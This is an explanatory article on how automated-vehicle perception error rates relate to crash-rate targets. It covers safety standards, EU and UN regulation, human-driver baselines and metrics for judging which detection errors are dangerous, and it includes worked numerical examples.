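# From perception error rates to crash-risk claims for automated vehicles

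## The two numbers to be connected: detector errors and crash-rate targets

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers steer, accelerate and brake for all or part of a journey. Examples include robotaxis, driverless shuttle buses and driverless lorries that run between two depots. Such a vehicle has to detect the cars, pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles around it before it can avoid them. Engineers call this task perception, and the software for it uses models that developers train on large collections of labelled sensor recordings. Developers count the models' mistakes on test recordings, one snapshot at a time, and usually report the percentage of objects that the software missed.

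Regulators and the public want a different figure, the number of crashes or injuries per hour or per kilometre of driving. An analyst can get from perception test results to this figure only through further steps, each with its own data and assumptions. These steps cover how long misses last, how often traffic is in a state in which a miss matters, how other drivers react, and how hard the vehicles hit. Both the detector error rate and the crash rate need clear definitions before these steps make sense.

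### From sensors to brakes

Most automated vehicles share a layout that *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Intel and the driving-system maker Mobileye, sums up as perceive, plan, act. MTBF stands for mean time between failures. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings several times a second. A frame is one time step of this data together with the perception output for it. In every frame a detector, usually a neural network, lists objects with their positions, sizes and types. A tracker links the detections over successive frames into one continuing object, called a track, and can maintain the track through short gaps in detection. The planner uses the tracks to predict where everyone is likely to be in the next few seconds and picks a path and a speed. Controllers turn that plan into steering and braking.

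An error at the start of this sequence can carry through to the end. The detector can omit a real object from its list (a false negative, or miss) or list an object that does not exist (a false positive, or false alarm). After a miss, the planner may compute a path through occupied space, and the vehicle fails to brake. After a false alarm, the vehicle may brake hard for no reason with another car close behind. Errors in distance and speed fall into the same two groups. Oboril and colleagues, for example, group an object that is nearer than reported with the misses, because in both cases the planner treats an unsafe situation as safe.

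Most of these errors do no harm. A detector can lose a car on the far side of a barrier for a minute without affecting the driving. A perception error is safety-relevant only if it changes the vehicle's behaviour in a way that can cause harm, and that depends on more than one frame. A car approaching a stationary lorry may have it in view for six seconds, or sixty frames at ten frames a second. One complete approach to one object is an encounter, and a crash happens within an encounter.

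### What a detector test counts

To test a detector, developers take recordings in which people have marked every object, run the detector on them and match its output against the marks. A match usually requires some minimum overlap between the reported box and the marked one. The share of marked objects with a match is the recall, and the miss rate is what remains:

miss rate = 1 − recall = (marked objects without a match) / (all marked objects)

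The sum runs over all frames, so the same lorry is counted again in each frame where it is marked. A thousand frames with five marked objects each give 5,000 entries, and a detector that matches 4,500 of them has a recall of 90% and a miss rate of 10%. Oboril and colleagues used PointPillars, a published research design for a lidar detector, which had a recall of about 90%. They describe it as an academic realisation and expect a production vehicle with several cameras, lidars and radars to do much better.

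This fraction involves neither hours nor kilometres. A lorry that stays in view for ten seconds contributes a hundred entries, while a child who steps out from behind a parked van half a second before the car arrives contributes five. A car parked across the street counts as much as the car directly ahead. A miss rate of 10% can mean that the detector occasionally drops every object for a tenth of a second, or that it reports nine objects without fault and never reports the tenth. A tracker can largely smooth over the brief gaps, but an object that is never reported can lead to a fatal crash.

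At ten frames a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames. If one car is ahead for the whole hour, the research detector, with its 10% miss rate, misses it in 3,600 of them. Oboril and colleagues aim for a vehicle-level target of one collision in a million to ten million hours. A million hours is 114 years of continuous driving, or 36 billion frames. If every missed frame caused a collision, the detector could miss the car only once in those 36 billion frames, but at its current rate it would miss it 3.6 billion times.

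Closing a gap of that size requires an argument that nearly all missed frames are harmless, with evidence of how small the harmful fraction is, because no plausible improvement to the detector would be enough by itself. This argument forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA and its partners for the British transport ministry, lists the practical contents of a safety case: a definition of the vehicle and its operation, safety analysis, test results, evidence of sound safety management, and a written explanation of why all this together supports the claim. UL 4600 gives guidance on building safety cases for autonomous products in general, and ISO/PAS 8800 does so for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The part of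 the safety case that derives a bound on vehicle-level risk from component error rates is the linking argument.

### How a developer arrives at a target

An argument linking detector errors to crash rates needs a target rate of harm that counts as acceptable. The main standard here is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that arises although nothing has broken, for example when glare from a low sun hides a cyclist from a camera and computer that are working as designed. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics.

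*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure step by step. The developer first lists hazardous behaviours, which are vehicle actions or failures to act that can lead to harm in some situations, such as braking without cause or failing to brake. The developer then removes any behaviour for which every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. For each remaining behaviour, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, the highest acceptable rate of harm. The developer next looks for weaknesses and for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that provoke a failure, such as low sun or an oddly shaped vehicle. The developer then chooses tests and sets a validation target for each one.

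People confuse the acceptance criterion with the validation target. An acceptance criterion is a maximum rate of harmful events in real traffic, such as a number of rear-end collisions per billion kilometres, and it applies regardless of how the vehicle is tested. A validation target is the test result that the developer takes to show that the criterion is met, such as a certain distance driven without any unintended braking. A vehicle can reach its validation target and still violate the criterion, through luck or because the test roads were too easy.

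ISO 21448 does not supply the acceptable rate. It lists rationales from which a developer may derive one:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer keeps reducing the risk until further reductions would cost out of all proportion to what they gain. The evidence is a study of which further measures are feasible.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). The new technology may add only a small amount to the death rate that people face anyway, so the yardstick comes from population statistics.
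- At least as good as existing systems, known by its French name *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB). The yardstick is a comparable system already in use.
- Positive risk balance (PRB). The technology must prevent more harm than it causes, in practice by comparison with human drivers.

Betschinske and colleagues know of only one alternative in the literature, "effectively no fleet incidents", from Stellet and colleagues.

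These rationales lead to different numbers, and one may lead to none. A stop-sign recogniser that fails on one sign in 200 might be as good as present methods allow and so satisfy ALARP, yet no one would want it to control a car at a junction. ALARP therefore needs a separate upper limit on risk. GAMAB needs a predecessor, which a robotaxi does not have unless one counts a taxi with its driver. MEM tends to produce very strict limits. For automated driving, that leaves positive risk balance as the natural choice. It also has the backing of the German transport ministry's ethics commission, which Oboril and colleagues quote as holding in 2017 that licensing is unjustifiable unless the systems promise less harm than human driving.

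An annex to the standard works through an example for automatic emergency braking. The hazardous behaviour is braking without cause, and the benchmark is the rate at which human drivers run into the car in front. The average distance between such collisions is

B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The annex suggests the upper bound for M and the lower bound for A, which makes B as long as the data allow and the requirement correspondingly strict. A safety factor above 1 can tighten it further, and a factor below 1 corrects for collisions in the statistics that followed a justified braking. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the benchmark is strict in one respect and generous in another. Most unintended brakings end without a collision, so equating the two is cautious. But the comparison also credits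 emergency braking with preventing every human rear-end collision, which no real system does.

### The human driver as a baseline

The same division gives the baseline that Oboril and colleagues use for motorways. For 2019 they take 19,980 accidents on German motorways, from the Federal Statistical Office, and 252.8 billion kilometres driven. At an assumed average of 100 km/h:

252.8 × 10⁹ km ÷ 100 km/h = 2.53 × 10⁹ hours

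2.53 × 10⁹ hours ÷ 19,980 = 1.3 × 10⁵ hours per accident

This is equivalent to one accident per 12.7 million kilometres. The assumed speed hardly matters, since the interval would be about 158,000 hours at 80 km/h and about 105,000 hours at 120 km/h.

The severity of the 19,980 accidents matters more. Oboril and colleagues label them S2 or S3, the upper two of four severity classes in ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal). German accident statistics instead sort casualties into killed, seriously injured and slightly injured, so the label is the paper's own conversion. If the count includes accidents with only slight injuries, severe accidents are rarer than one in 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, and the baseline is too easy to beat.

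A second problem has the opposite effect. An accident between two cars counts once in the numerator, but the driving time of both cars counts in the denominator. If every accident involved two vehicles, a vehicle would be in an accident about once every 63,000 hours. A company that counts each collision of its own vehicles is counting involvements, so it should compare its rate with one per 63,000 hours. Comparing it with one per 1.3 × 10⁵ hours would make its vehicles look up to twice as bad as they are.

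Oboril and colleagues consider 10 to 100 times better than a human driver a good target for an automated vehicle. With the human baseline rounded to 10⁵ hours between collisions, the target is 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours. Positive risk balance alone would only require the vehicle to be better than the baseline. The factor of 10 to 100 adds a margin to that requirement, and the paper does not derive it.

### Figures and standards in the rules

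*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles in the EU. Under point 7.1.1 of its Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them. A footnote to this point gives an example based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, in which one "could" consider 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation (one death in ten million hours) for market introduction.

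The EU figure matches the upper target of Oboril and colleagues, but theirs is ten million hours between collisions, with accidents causing severe or fatal injuries as the baseline, while the EU's is ten million hours between deaths. Since most severe accidents kill nobody, a vehicle could meet the EU figure and miss the other target by a wide margin.

| Figure | Event | Hours per event | Frames per event, at 10 a second |
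|---|---|---|---|
| German motorways 2019, human drivers | accident, labelled severe | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁹ |
| Ten times better than a human driver | collision | 10⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| A hundred times better | collision | 10⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |
| EU footnote, indicative | death | 10⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |

On the reading of Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), the footnote is hardly binding, and its figure is merely one example. Their guide, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is itself voluntary. A manufacturer may use any quantitative or qualitative metric, such as deaths per kilometre, deaths per trip or involvement in fatal accidents, as long as it shows that the vehicle is no more dangerous than a comparable service in the same conditions. A robotaxi is compared with a taxi, an automated shuttle with a bus,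 and an automated depot-to-depot lorry with a human-driven one. The conditions are those of the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the system is supposed to drive.

According to the guide, accident data serve this purpose poorly. Countries define and under-report accidents differently. Data broken down finely enough to match one ODD may not exist, in which case manufacturers may have to use expert judgement. The statistics also average over all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, while manufacturers must also take into account, where data exist, how competent and careful drivers perform. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the bias is especially large for fatal accidents, since the people in them are not typical careful drivers. These problems support a limit stricter than the average but do not establish how much stricter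 it should be.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the law in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated parking. It did not change Annex II, so the footnote remains in force. The arrangement that the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to when the original regulation was a draft also remains. ETSC argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it. The objection has merit because two manufacturers with similar vehicles can arrive at different ceilings, and the approval authority then has to judge the choice of ceiling as well as the evidence for staying under it.

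The newest international rules move further from fixed numbers. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as No. 185, covering vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk and keep monitoring performance on the road. The January draft of a companion text set the standard as at least the level of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). In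 March the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, identified the safety case as central to the draft. In the safety case, the manufacturer has to argue that the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, is not unreasonable.

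British advice is similar. A HORIBA MIRA study of low-speed vehicles, which is not itself a rule, recommended that manufacturers argue safety case by case, without a universal numerical threshold. However, it calls for numbers for the machine-learning parts, including the sensitivity of object classification and the accuracy of positions and speeds. A regulator who followed this advice would receive precise figures for perception and a reasoned judgement for the vehicle, and would depend on an argument linking the two.

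The technical specification ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving systems, also addresses the amount of testing. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of it, according to which about as much real-world test driving "seems appropriate" for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but may ask a person to take over, as for the best level 2 systems, which a person supervises throughout. They observe that the usual way of deriving test distances gives an infeasible figure for the higher levels. The draft recommends a feasible amount of driving, but the statistical case that this amount is enough has to come from elsewhere.

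### From accepted harm to tolerable behaviour

An acceptance criterion in deaths or severe injuries is awkward to test, because such events are rare even for a poor system. ISO 21448 therefore allows a translation into the rate of the hazardous behaviour itself, which is higher. In the notation of Betschinske and colleagues:

A_H = P(S | C) × P(C | E) × P(E | HB) × R_HB

Here A_H is the accepted rate of harm and R_HB the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E | HB) is the exposure term, the probability that the vehicle is in circumstances with a potential for harm when the behaviour occurs. P(C | E) is the probability that, in those circumstances, nobody can control the outcome. P(S | C) is the probability that the uncontrolled outcome is as severe as the criterion specifies. Solved for the behaviour:

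R_HB = A_H / [P(S | C) × P(C | E) × P(E | HB)]

As an example with invented values, suppose that unintended hard braking may cause at most one severe accident per million hours. Another vehicle is following closely in 20% of cases, it cannot stop in time in 10% of those, and 5% of the resulting collisions are severe. The probability that an unintended braking event causes a severe accident is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the tolerable rate of such events is 10⁻³ per hour, or once in a thousand hours. The three probabilities make the requirement a thousand times easier to test, but the safety claim now depends on them. If each is really three times as large, a vehicle that brakes unintentionally at the tolerable rate meets the requirement but causes 27 times the accepted number of severe accidents.

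Putze and colleagues, whose critique Betschinske and colleagues report, object that this formula assumes each factor depends only on the one before it. Low sun can break this assumption by both provoking the false alarm and blinding the driver behind, so that the follower fails to stop more often when a false alarm occurs. They also object that the formula treats one hazardous behaviour as the only source of harm. When several behaviours contribute, the formula has to sum their probabilities.

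The most serious objection is that the probabilities can depend on the system under test. An emergency brake acts for a second or two in a situation that a human driver created, but a vehicle that drives all the time creates its own situations through its choice of speed, lane and following distance. If it drives more slowly than the traffic around it, it will collect close followers, and the 20% in the example may become 40%. Exposure measured from recordings of human traffic is then wrong for that vehicle, whose own exposure can change suddenly with a software update. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own model, which takes its traffic data from drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways. Putze and colleagues proposed a notation that keeps the extra dependencies and extends the chain back to the triggering condition. This corrects the formula, but the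 data for it must still come from the vehicle itself, driving as it will when deployed.

A further split brings the target close to perception. For a behaviour that needs a trigger, the expected rate is

E[HB] = P(HB | trigger) × E[trigger]

an approach that goes back to Vaicenavicius and colleagues and that ISO 21448 has taken into an annex. In the annex's example the behaviour is failing to detect an object until a crash is unavoidable, which can happen only if there is an object. Suppose a vehicle meets 20 objects an hour for which it must brake or steer, and the tolerable rate of such failures is 10⁻⁶ per hour. It may then fail in 5 × 10⁻⁸ of these encounters, or one in 20 million. The denominator is now encounters, while the detector test has objects in frames, and a recall of 90% or of 99.9% cannot simply stand in for the number that the target calls for.

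### Perception's share of the budget

Perception is not the only thing that can cause a crash. Ciuffo and colleagues name hardware and electronic failures and security attacks as sources of residual risk alongside functional insufficiencies, the family to which missed objects belong. The planner can also choose badly. Safety engineers treat the acceptance criterion as a budget and give each source a part of it:

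λ_perception + λ_planning + λ_hardware + λ_security + … ≤ A_H

where each λ is the rate of harm from one source. If the total is one severe accident in a million hours and perception receives a quarter, harm from perception errors may occur once in four million hours. Misses and false alarms then have to divide the quarter between them. The split is the developer's decision, and it is worth checking, because a generous share for perception is only as good as the evidence that the other sources fit into what remains.

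Oboril and colleagues in effect assign the entire error budget to perception. They rely on redundant hardware for steering and brakes, and for planning on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances and reactions developed at Mobileye. They also leave out false alarms, which in their motorway data do serious damage only if they last more than a second, so misses get the full budget. For a target of 10⁶ hours, they arrive at an allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses an hour, or one in 200,000 hours. Giving misses half the budget would make it one in 400,000, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. But it is a big assumption that planning contributes nothing, particularly from engineers whose employers developed the planning rules.

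Within the vehicle, the arithmetic depends on how component failures combine. If any one failure is enough to cause harm, the rates add, as in the budget above. If harm requires several failures at once, such as in the camera and the radar, developers would like to multiply the probabilities, which allows each part to perform far worse. Ciuffo and colleagues accept dividing the criterion into sub-criteria on this basis only if the system's architecture establishes a degree of statistical independence. They also warn that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because functional insufficiencies tend to appear in rare conditions. Dense fog can weaken the camera, the lidar and the planner's predictions together, and estimates from separate tests in fair weather will not include this effect.

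Given a share, the analyst can follow the causal chain from detector errors to injuries and deaths. The chain begins with frame errors, the misses counted in a test on recordings. Some misses last long enough, or come at such a moment, that the tracker drops an object or never starts a track, so the planner has no track of it. This becomes dangerous if the object is in or near the vehicle's path and there is little time for a late reaction. Some dangerous situations end in a collision, while others are resolved by a late detection or a swerve by the other driver. Whether a collision injures or kills depends on the impact speed and on whether the person hit is in a car or on foot.

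## Deciding which perception errors are dangerous

To turn perception errors in individual frames into a risk figure, an analyst needs a rule for identifying the few that are dangerous. Several kinds of rule exist, and they can give very different counts of dangerous errors on the same recordings.

### Why the standard scores do not fit

A detector attaches a confidence value to every object it reports, and the developer discards reports below some threshold. A higher threshold removes false alarms but adds misses. Researchers therefore often judge a detector over all thresholds at once by plotting its precision, the share of reports that match a real object, against its recall. The area under this curve is the average precision, and the mean over classes such as cars and pedestrians is the mean average precision (mAP).

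A vehicle runs at one threshold, so an average over all thresholds does not describe its behaviour. Recall at the chosen threshold is closer to what a risk calculation needs, but *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that it gives a distant parked car the same weight as a car on a collision course. False alarms have the same problem. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out that a detector that always reports a phantom car directly ahead gets roughly the same mAP as one that reports it 30 metres behind.

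The scores also depend on what counts as a match. Some tests require the reported and marked boxes to overlap by 70%, while others limit the distance between their centres. With the 2-metre limit that Kaul and colleagues use, a car reported 1.9 metres too far away counts as correct, while one reported 2.1 metres out of place counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although a planner could probably handle that error. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys that found more than ten variants of the mAP calculation, so a developer could choose one that gives a flattering score.

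Still, the standard scores distinguish better detectors from worse ones quite well. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors (eight designs, each at two stages of training) into the same driving software and ran them on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions affected what it met next, whereas an open-loop test only compares outputs with a recording. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and all correlations are given as absolute values. The correlation was 0.91 for the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which adds accuracy in position, size, heading and speed. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation to 0.955.

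These results support using average precision to choose between detectors, but they do not give a collision rate for any detector on a real road. They also do not show whether a good detector's few remaining misses are harmless, and meeting a target of one collision in a million hours depends on those misses.

### Rules based on distance and speed

Oboril and colleagues tie safety relevance to the planner's decision: an error counts only if it triggers an emergency manoeuvre that nobody needs or prevents one that is necessary. To find such errors, they use the safe following distance from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules. A frame contains a safety-relevant miss if

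d_perceived > d_RSS > d_real

A perception error is dangerous when the vehicle appears to have enough room but does not. An object the detector misses has an infinite perceived distance. The reverse error, in which the vehicle has enough room but appears not to, causes unneeded braking.

For a stationary obstacle the required distance is roughly the stopping distance. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², this is

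36.1 × 0.5 + 36.1² / (2 × 8) ≈ 18 + 82 = 100 m

Suppose a lorry is standing 90 metres ahead of a vehicle that brakes for obstacles within 100 metres. Placing the lorry at 110 metres is a dangerous error, but placing it at 95 metres is not, because the vehicle still brakes. Failing to detect a lorry at 150 metres is not yet dangerous, but it becomes so if the detector still misses the lorry when the vehicle is within 100 metres of it. At 50 km/h the braking threshold falls to 19 metres, so the same detector output contains far fewer dangerous errors.

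The rule needs only true and perceived distances and speeds, so it is easy to apply to large recordings. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Buerkle and colleagues also used the rule in reverse, starting from an acceptable collision severity and deriving the largest position error that a tracked object may have. They did not connect this limit to the vehicle's overall risk.

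Other rules are based on the shape of the error. Liao and colleagues (2022) require a reported box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and to be no farther away than the object. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop simulation in which a score combining this rule with NDS had a correlation of 0.93 with the collision rate, compared with 0.81 for NDS alone and 0.70 for mAP. The mAP figure is well below the 0.90 of Schreier and colleagues, so such correlations evidently do not carry over from one set of detectors and driving software to another. The rule by itself also gives a perfect score to a detector that places every box directly in front of the bumper. Its inventors acknowledge this and want it used alongside the accuracy scores.

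*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the RSS distances to decide which objects a detector must not miss. In its results, a recall of 0.50 corresponds to a safety score of 0.47, and a recall of 0.35 to a safety score of 0.58. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection and models of injury severity. Both papers warn that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

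All distance rules are weak at accounting for the vehicle's path. A car 15 metres ahead is dangerous in the vehicle's own lane and usually harmless two lanes over. Kaul and colleagues compute the peak braking that each missed object would have demanded, and score only objects that could collide with the vehicle within five seconds. Their main filter allows for any moderate braking, acceleration or steering by both parties and does not use lane information. On recordings from the nuScenes dataset, it kept 12,446 missed objects, of which 2,946 were critical, meaning they called for at least 4 m/s² of braking. But about 90% of the missed cars in this critical group were not in the vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres. A stricter filter, which assumes that everyone carries on along one predicted course, kept 303 missed objects, 47 of them critical, but it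 may exclude collisions that a later swerve would cause. The number of critical misses differs by a factor of 63 between the two filters, and any risk figure based on that number would differ by as much.

### A ranking that reverses

An invented example shows how a relevance rule affects a comparison. A test recording contains 10,000 object labels, with each object labelled once in every frame where it appears. In 400 of these labels, the object is in the vehicle's path and closer than the required distance.

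| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among all 10,000 entries | 500 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 90% |
| Misses among the 400 dangerous entries | 40 | 8 |
| Miss rate where it matters | 10% | 2% |

Detector B often misses small, distant cars. Detector A finds those but has trouble with large vehicles at close range, perhaps because they fill most of the image. A has higher recall, but it makes five times as many dangerous misses as B. Counting only dangerous misses is a more useful measure, but it leaves a smaller sample. B's score is now based on eight frames, all of which may come from one approach to one lorry.

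### Scores computed through the planner

If the planner decides what the vehicle does, an analyst can simply run it twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. Path, speed and lane then enter automatically. Philion and colleagues trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories to predict where a vehicle will be over the next four seconds, as a probability for each cell of a grid. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences between the two predictions over the time steps Δ:

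PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x_Δ | detected objects) )

Here x_Δ is the vehicle's position after Δ seconds, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. A perfect detector scores 0. When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which PKL and the standard scores disagreed, the people agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

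That is evidence about human intuition, not about crashes. PKL assumes that other road users do not react within the four seconds. It also measures how much the plan changes, regardless of whether the new plan is more dangerous or merely slower.

Schreier and colleagues tested simpler scores of this family, based on the distance in metres between the two planned paths. The correlation with collisions was 0.77 for the average distance and 0.65 for the distance at the end of the path, both lower than the correlation for average precision. These figures are rough because the experiment included only 16 detectors. If the detectors are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and 0.44 to 0.92 for the average distance. The experiment gives no reason to trust planner-based scores more than the standard ones, but it is too small to show which correlate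 better with collisions.

A planner-based score also depends on the planner used to compute it. Li and Yang, in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), caution that scores are comparable only within one planner. Pham Cong and Ho, in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), ran camera detectors at low and high resolution and recorded whether the higher resolution improved the decisions of two driving programs. The change affected both programs in 79 frames, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other. On another dataset, the same detections changed the safety result in 45 of 1,440 situations for one published planner and in 5 for another. The share of errors that are dangerous therefore depends on both the detector and the planner, and an update to either can change it.

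On 34,149 frames from 850 recorded scenes, the higher resolution changed the result of a simple braking controller in 2,893 cases and made it worse in 47% of those. Across all the datasets and planners tested, between 34% and 62% of the changed results were worse. In one frame that counts as an improvement by the usual scores, the detector found a bus that it had missed at the lower resolution. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but the position estimate put it inside, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

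It is uncertain whether such single-frame judgements predict what happens over a whole drive. Pham Cong and Ho continued some of the situations in a closed-loop simulation for eight seconds. In the 70 cases where the safety result changed, the direction of the change agreed with the single-frame judgement 57% of the time (95% interval 41% to 73%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Two further methods use the planner without first comparing detections with labeled data. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at one location after another and check whether the planned action changes. This maps the places where a missed object would matter, without requiring knowledge of whether one is there. The map shrinks as braking gets harder and is empty at full braking, because another object could not make the vehicle brake harder. A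 false detection that triggers full braking can therefore hide a real miss, so the method also re-checks the detections behind the current action. It is meant to save computing time by examining only the important parts of the image closely. On three datasets, it produced the same braking decision as a full high-resolution check in about 98% of frames. That check is also a detector, so objects that both miss are not counted as errors.

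*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante et al., 2023) describes a method for estimating the risk from perception failures while the vehicle is driving. When a monitor flags a possible failure, the software constructs a plausible alternative version of the surroundings and computes how much riskier the current plan would be in it. If the difference is large, the vehicle performs a safety manoeuvre. In tests on the NuPlan dataset, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best competing method. The method can only assess failures that the monitor detects, but a safety case must also account for undetected failures.

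### Patterns of errors for a named hazard

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works backward from a crash to the perception errors that could cause it, whereas the methods so far start with an error and determine its effects. System-level hazard analysis already supplies descriptions of crashes. In one, a vehicle waiting to turn left begins the turn although an oncoming car is too close to stop in time. The analyst then determines which sequences of perception errors would make the vehicle begin that turn. The detector might miss the oncoming car for several frames, or report it as slower or farther away than it is. The scenario together with these sequences is called a hazardous misperception pattern.

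Patterns are built from conditions on single frames. One such condition is a miss within 20 metres of the vehicle, and a pattern might require it in at least 30% of the frames of an approach. A comparable pattern for a stopped car comes up again later, with numbers. The great advantage of this form is that it produces probabilities that fit into a risk calculation:

crash rate from one pattern = rate of the scenario × P(pattern | scenario) × P(crash | pattern, scenario)

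It also deals with sequences, where the distance rules and most planner-based scores judge one frame at a time.

The method requires someone to find the dangerous sequences for each hazard by analysis and experiment, and then argue that the pattern includes all of them. A sequence belongs to a pattern only if it makes the vehicle crash in that scenario, so the pattern agrees with closed-loop driving by definition. That agreement is only as good as the simulator or test track used to establish it, and the work has to be repeated if the planner changes. The total excludes hazards that nobody listed.

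### False alarms and the choice of threshold

The main danger of a false alarm is a collision with the car behind, which Oboril and colleagues left out of their motorway calculation. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes full braking for one second leads to a severe collision only if the follower is less than 20 metres behind, a gap of about half a second. Yu and colleagues criticise the omission and derive separate requirements for misses and false alarms. Their objection matters more in dense traffic, where short gaps are common.

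How long false alarms last matters as well as how many there are. Kaul and colleagues score a false alarm by the speed the vehicle would lose, which is the alarm's duration multiplied by the average braking it would require. One phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the vehicle by 26 km/h. On nuScenes, the AB3DMOT pipeline produced fewer phantom cars than the CenterPoint detector (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and the total speed loss was 50% greater. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, the order was reversed. The BEVFusion detector, which combines lidar and cameras, produced only 3,440 phantom cars on nuScenes, but it missed more real cars than either of the others, and more of its misses required hard braking (919 against 696 for AB3DMOT).

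Part of this pattern may come from the confidence threshold. Kaul and colleagues set it to 0.1 for all three, which they note gives each a different balance of misses and false alarms. If we know how likely a miss and a false alarm each are to cause harm, we can calculate which balance causes the least harm. The following invented figures cover 100,000 hours of driving and assume that one in ten dangerous missed encounters and one in a thousand unneeded hard brakings end in a severe crash.

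| Threshold | Dangerous missed encounters | Unneeded hard brakings | Severe crashes | Severe crashes if followers are closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 200 | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 600 | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 | 0.8 + 6.0 = 6.8 |

The middle threshold is best at first. In the last column, vehicles follow more closely, which makes each unneeded braking three times as dangerous, and the highest threshold becomes the best even though the detector is the same. A developer who lowers the threshold to meet a target for misses can therefore raise the total risk. Developers can't use mAP to choose the threshold, because it is identical for all three rows.

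It is also unclear from real data whether unneeded or insufficient braking accounts for more of the harm. In most of Pham Cong and Ho's braking tests, unneeded braking made up between 73% and 96% of the harm from higher resolution. On the full set of 850 scenes, however, insufficient braking made up 60%. That share fell to 23% when they changed the definition of necessary braking to allow for the car in front braking too.

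### Driving without an object list

Every rule above compares a list of detected objects with the truth. Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that developers train one neural network as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. Some of these networks still output an object list along the way. Liao and colleagues retrained one of them, SparseDrive, with a heavier penalty for errors on the near side of an object. The collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while its NDS fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer who selected by NDS would have kept the version with the higher collision rate. But the test used nuScenes recordings, in which other road users cannot respond to the vehicle, so the 30% reduction may not hold in traffic.

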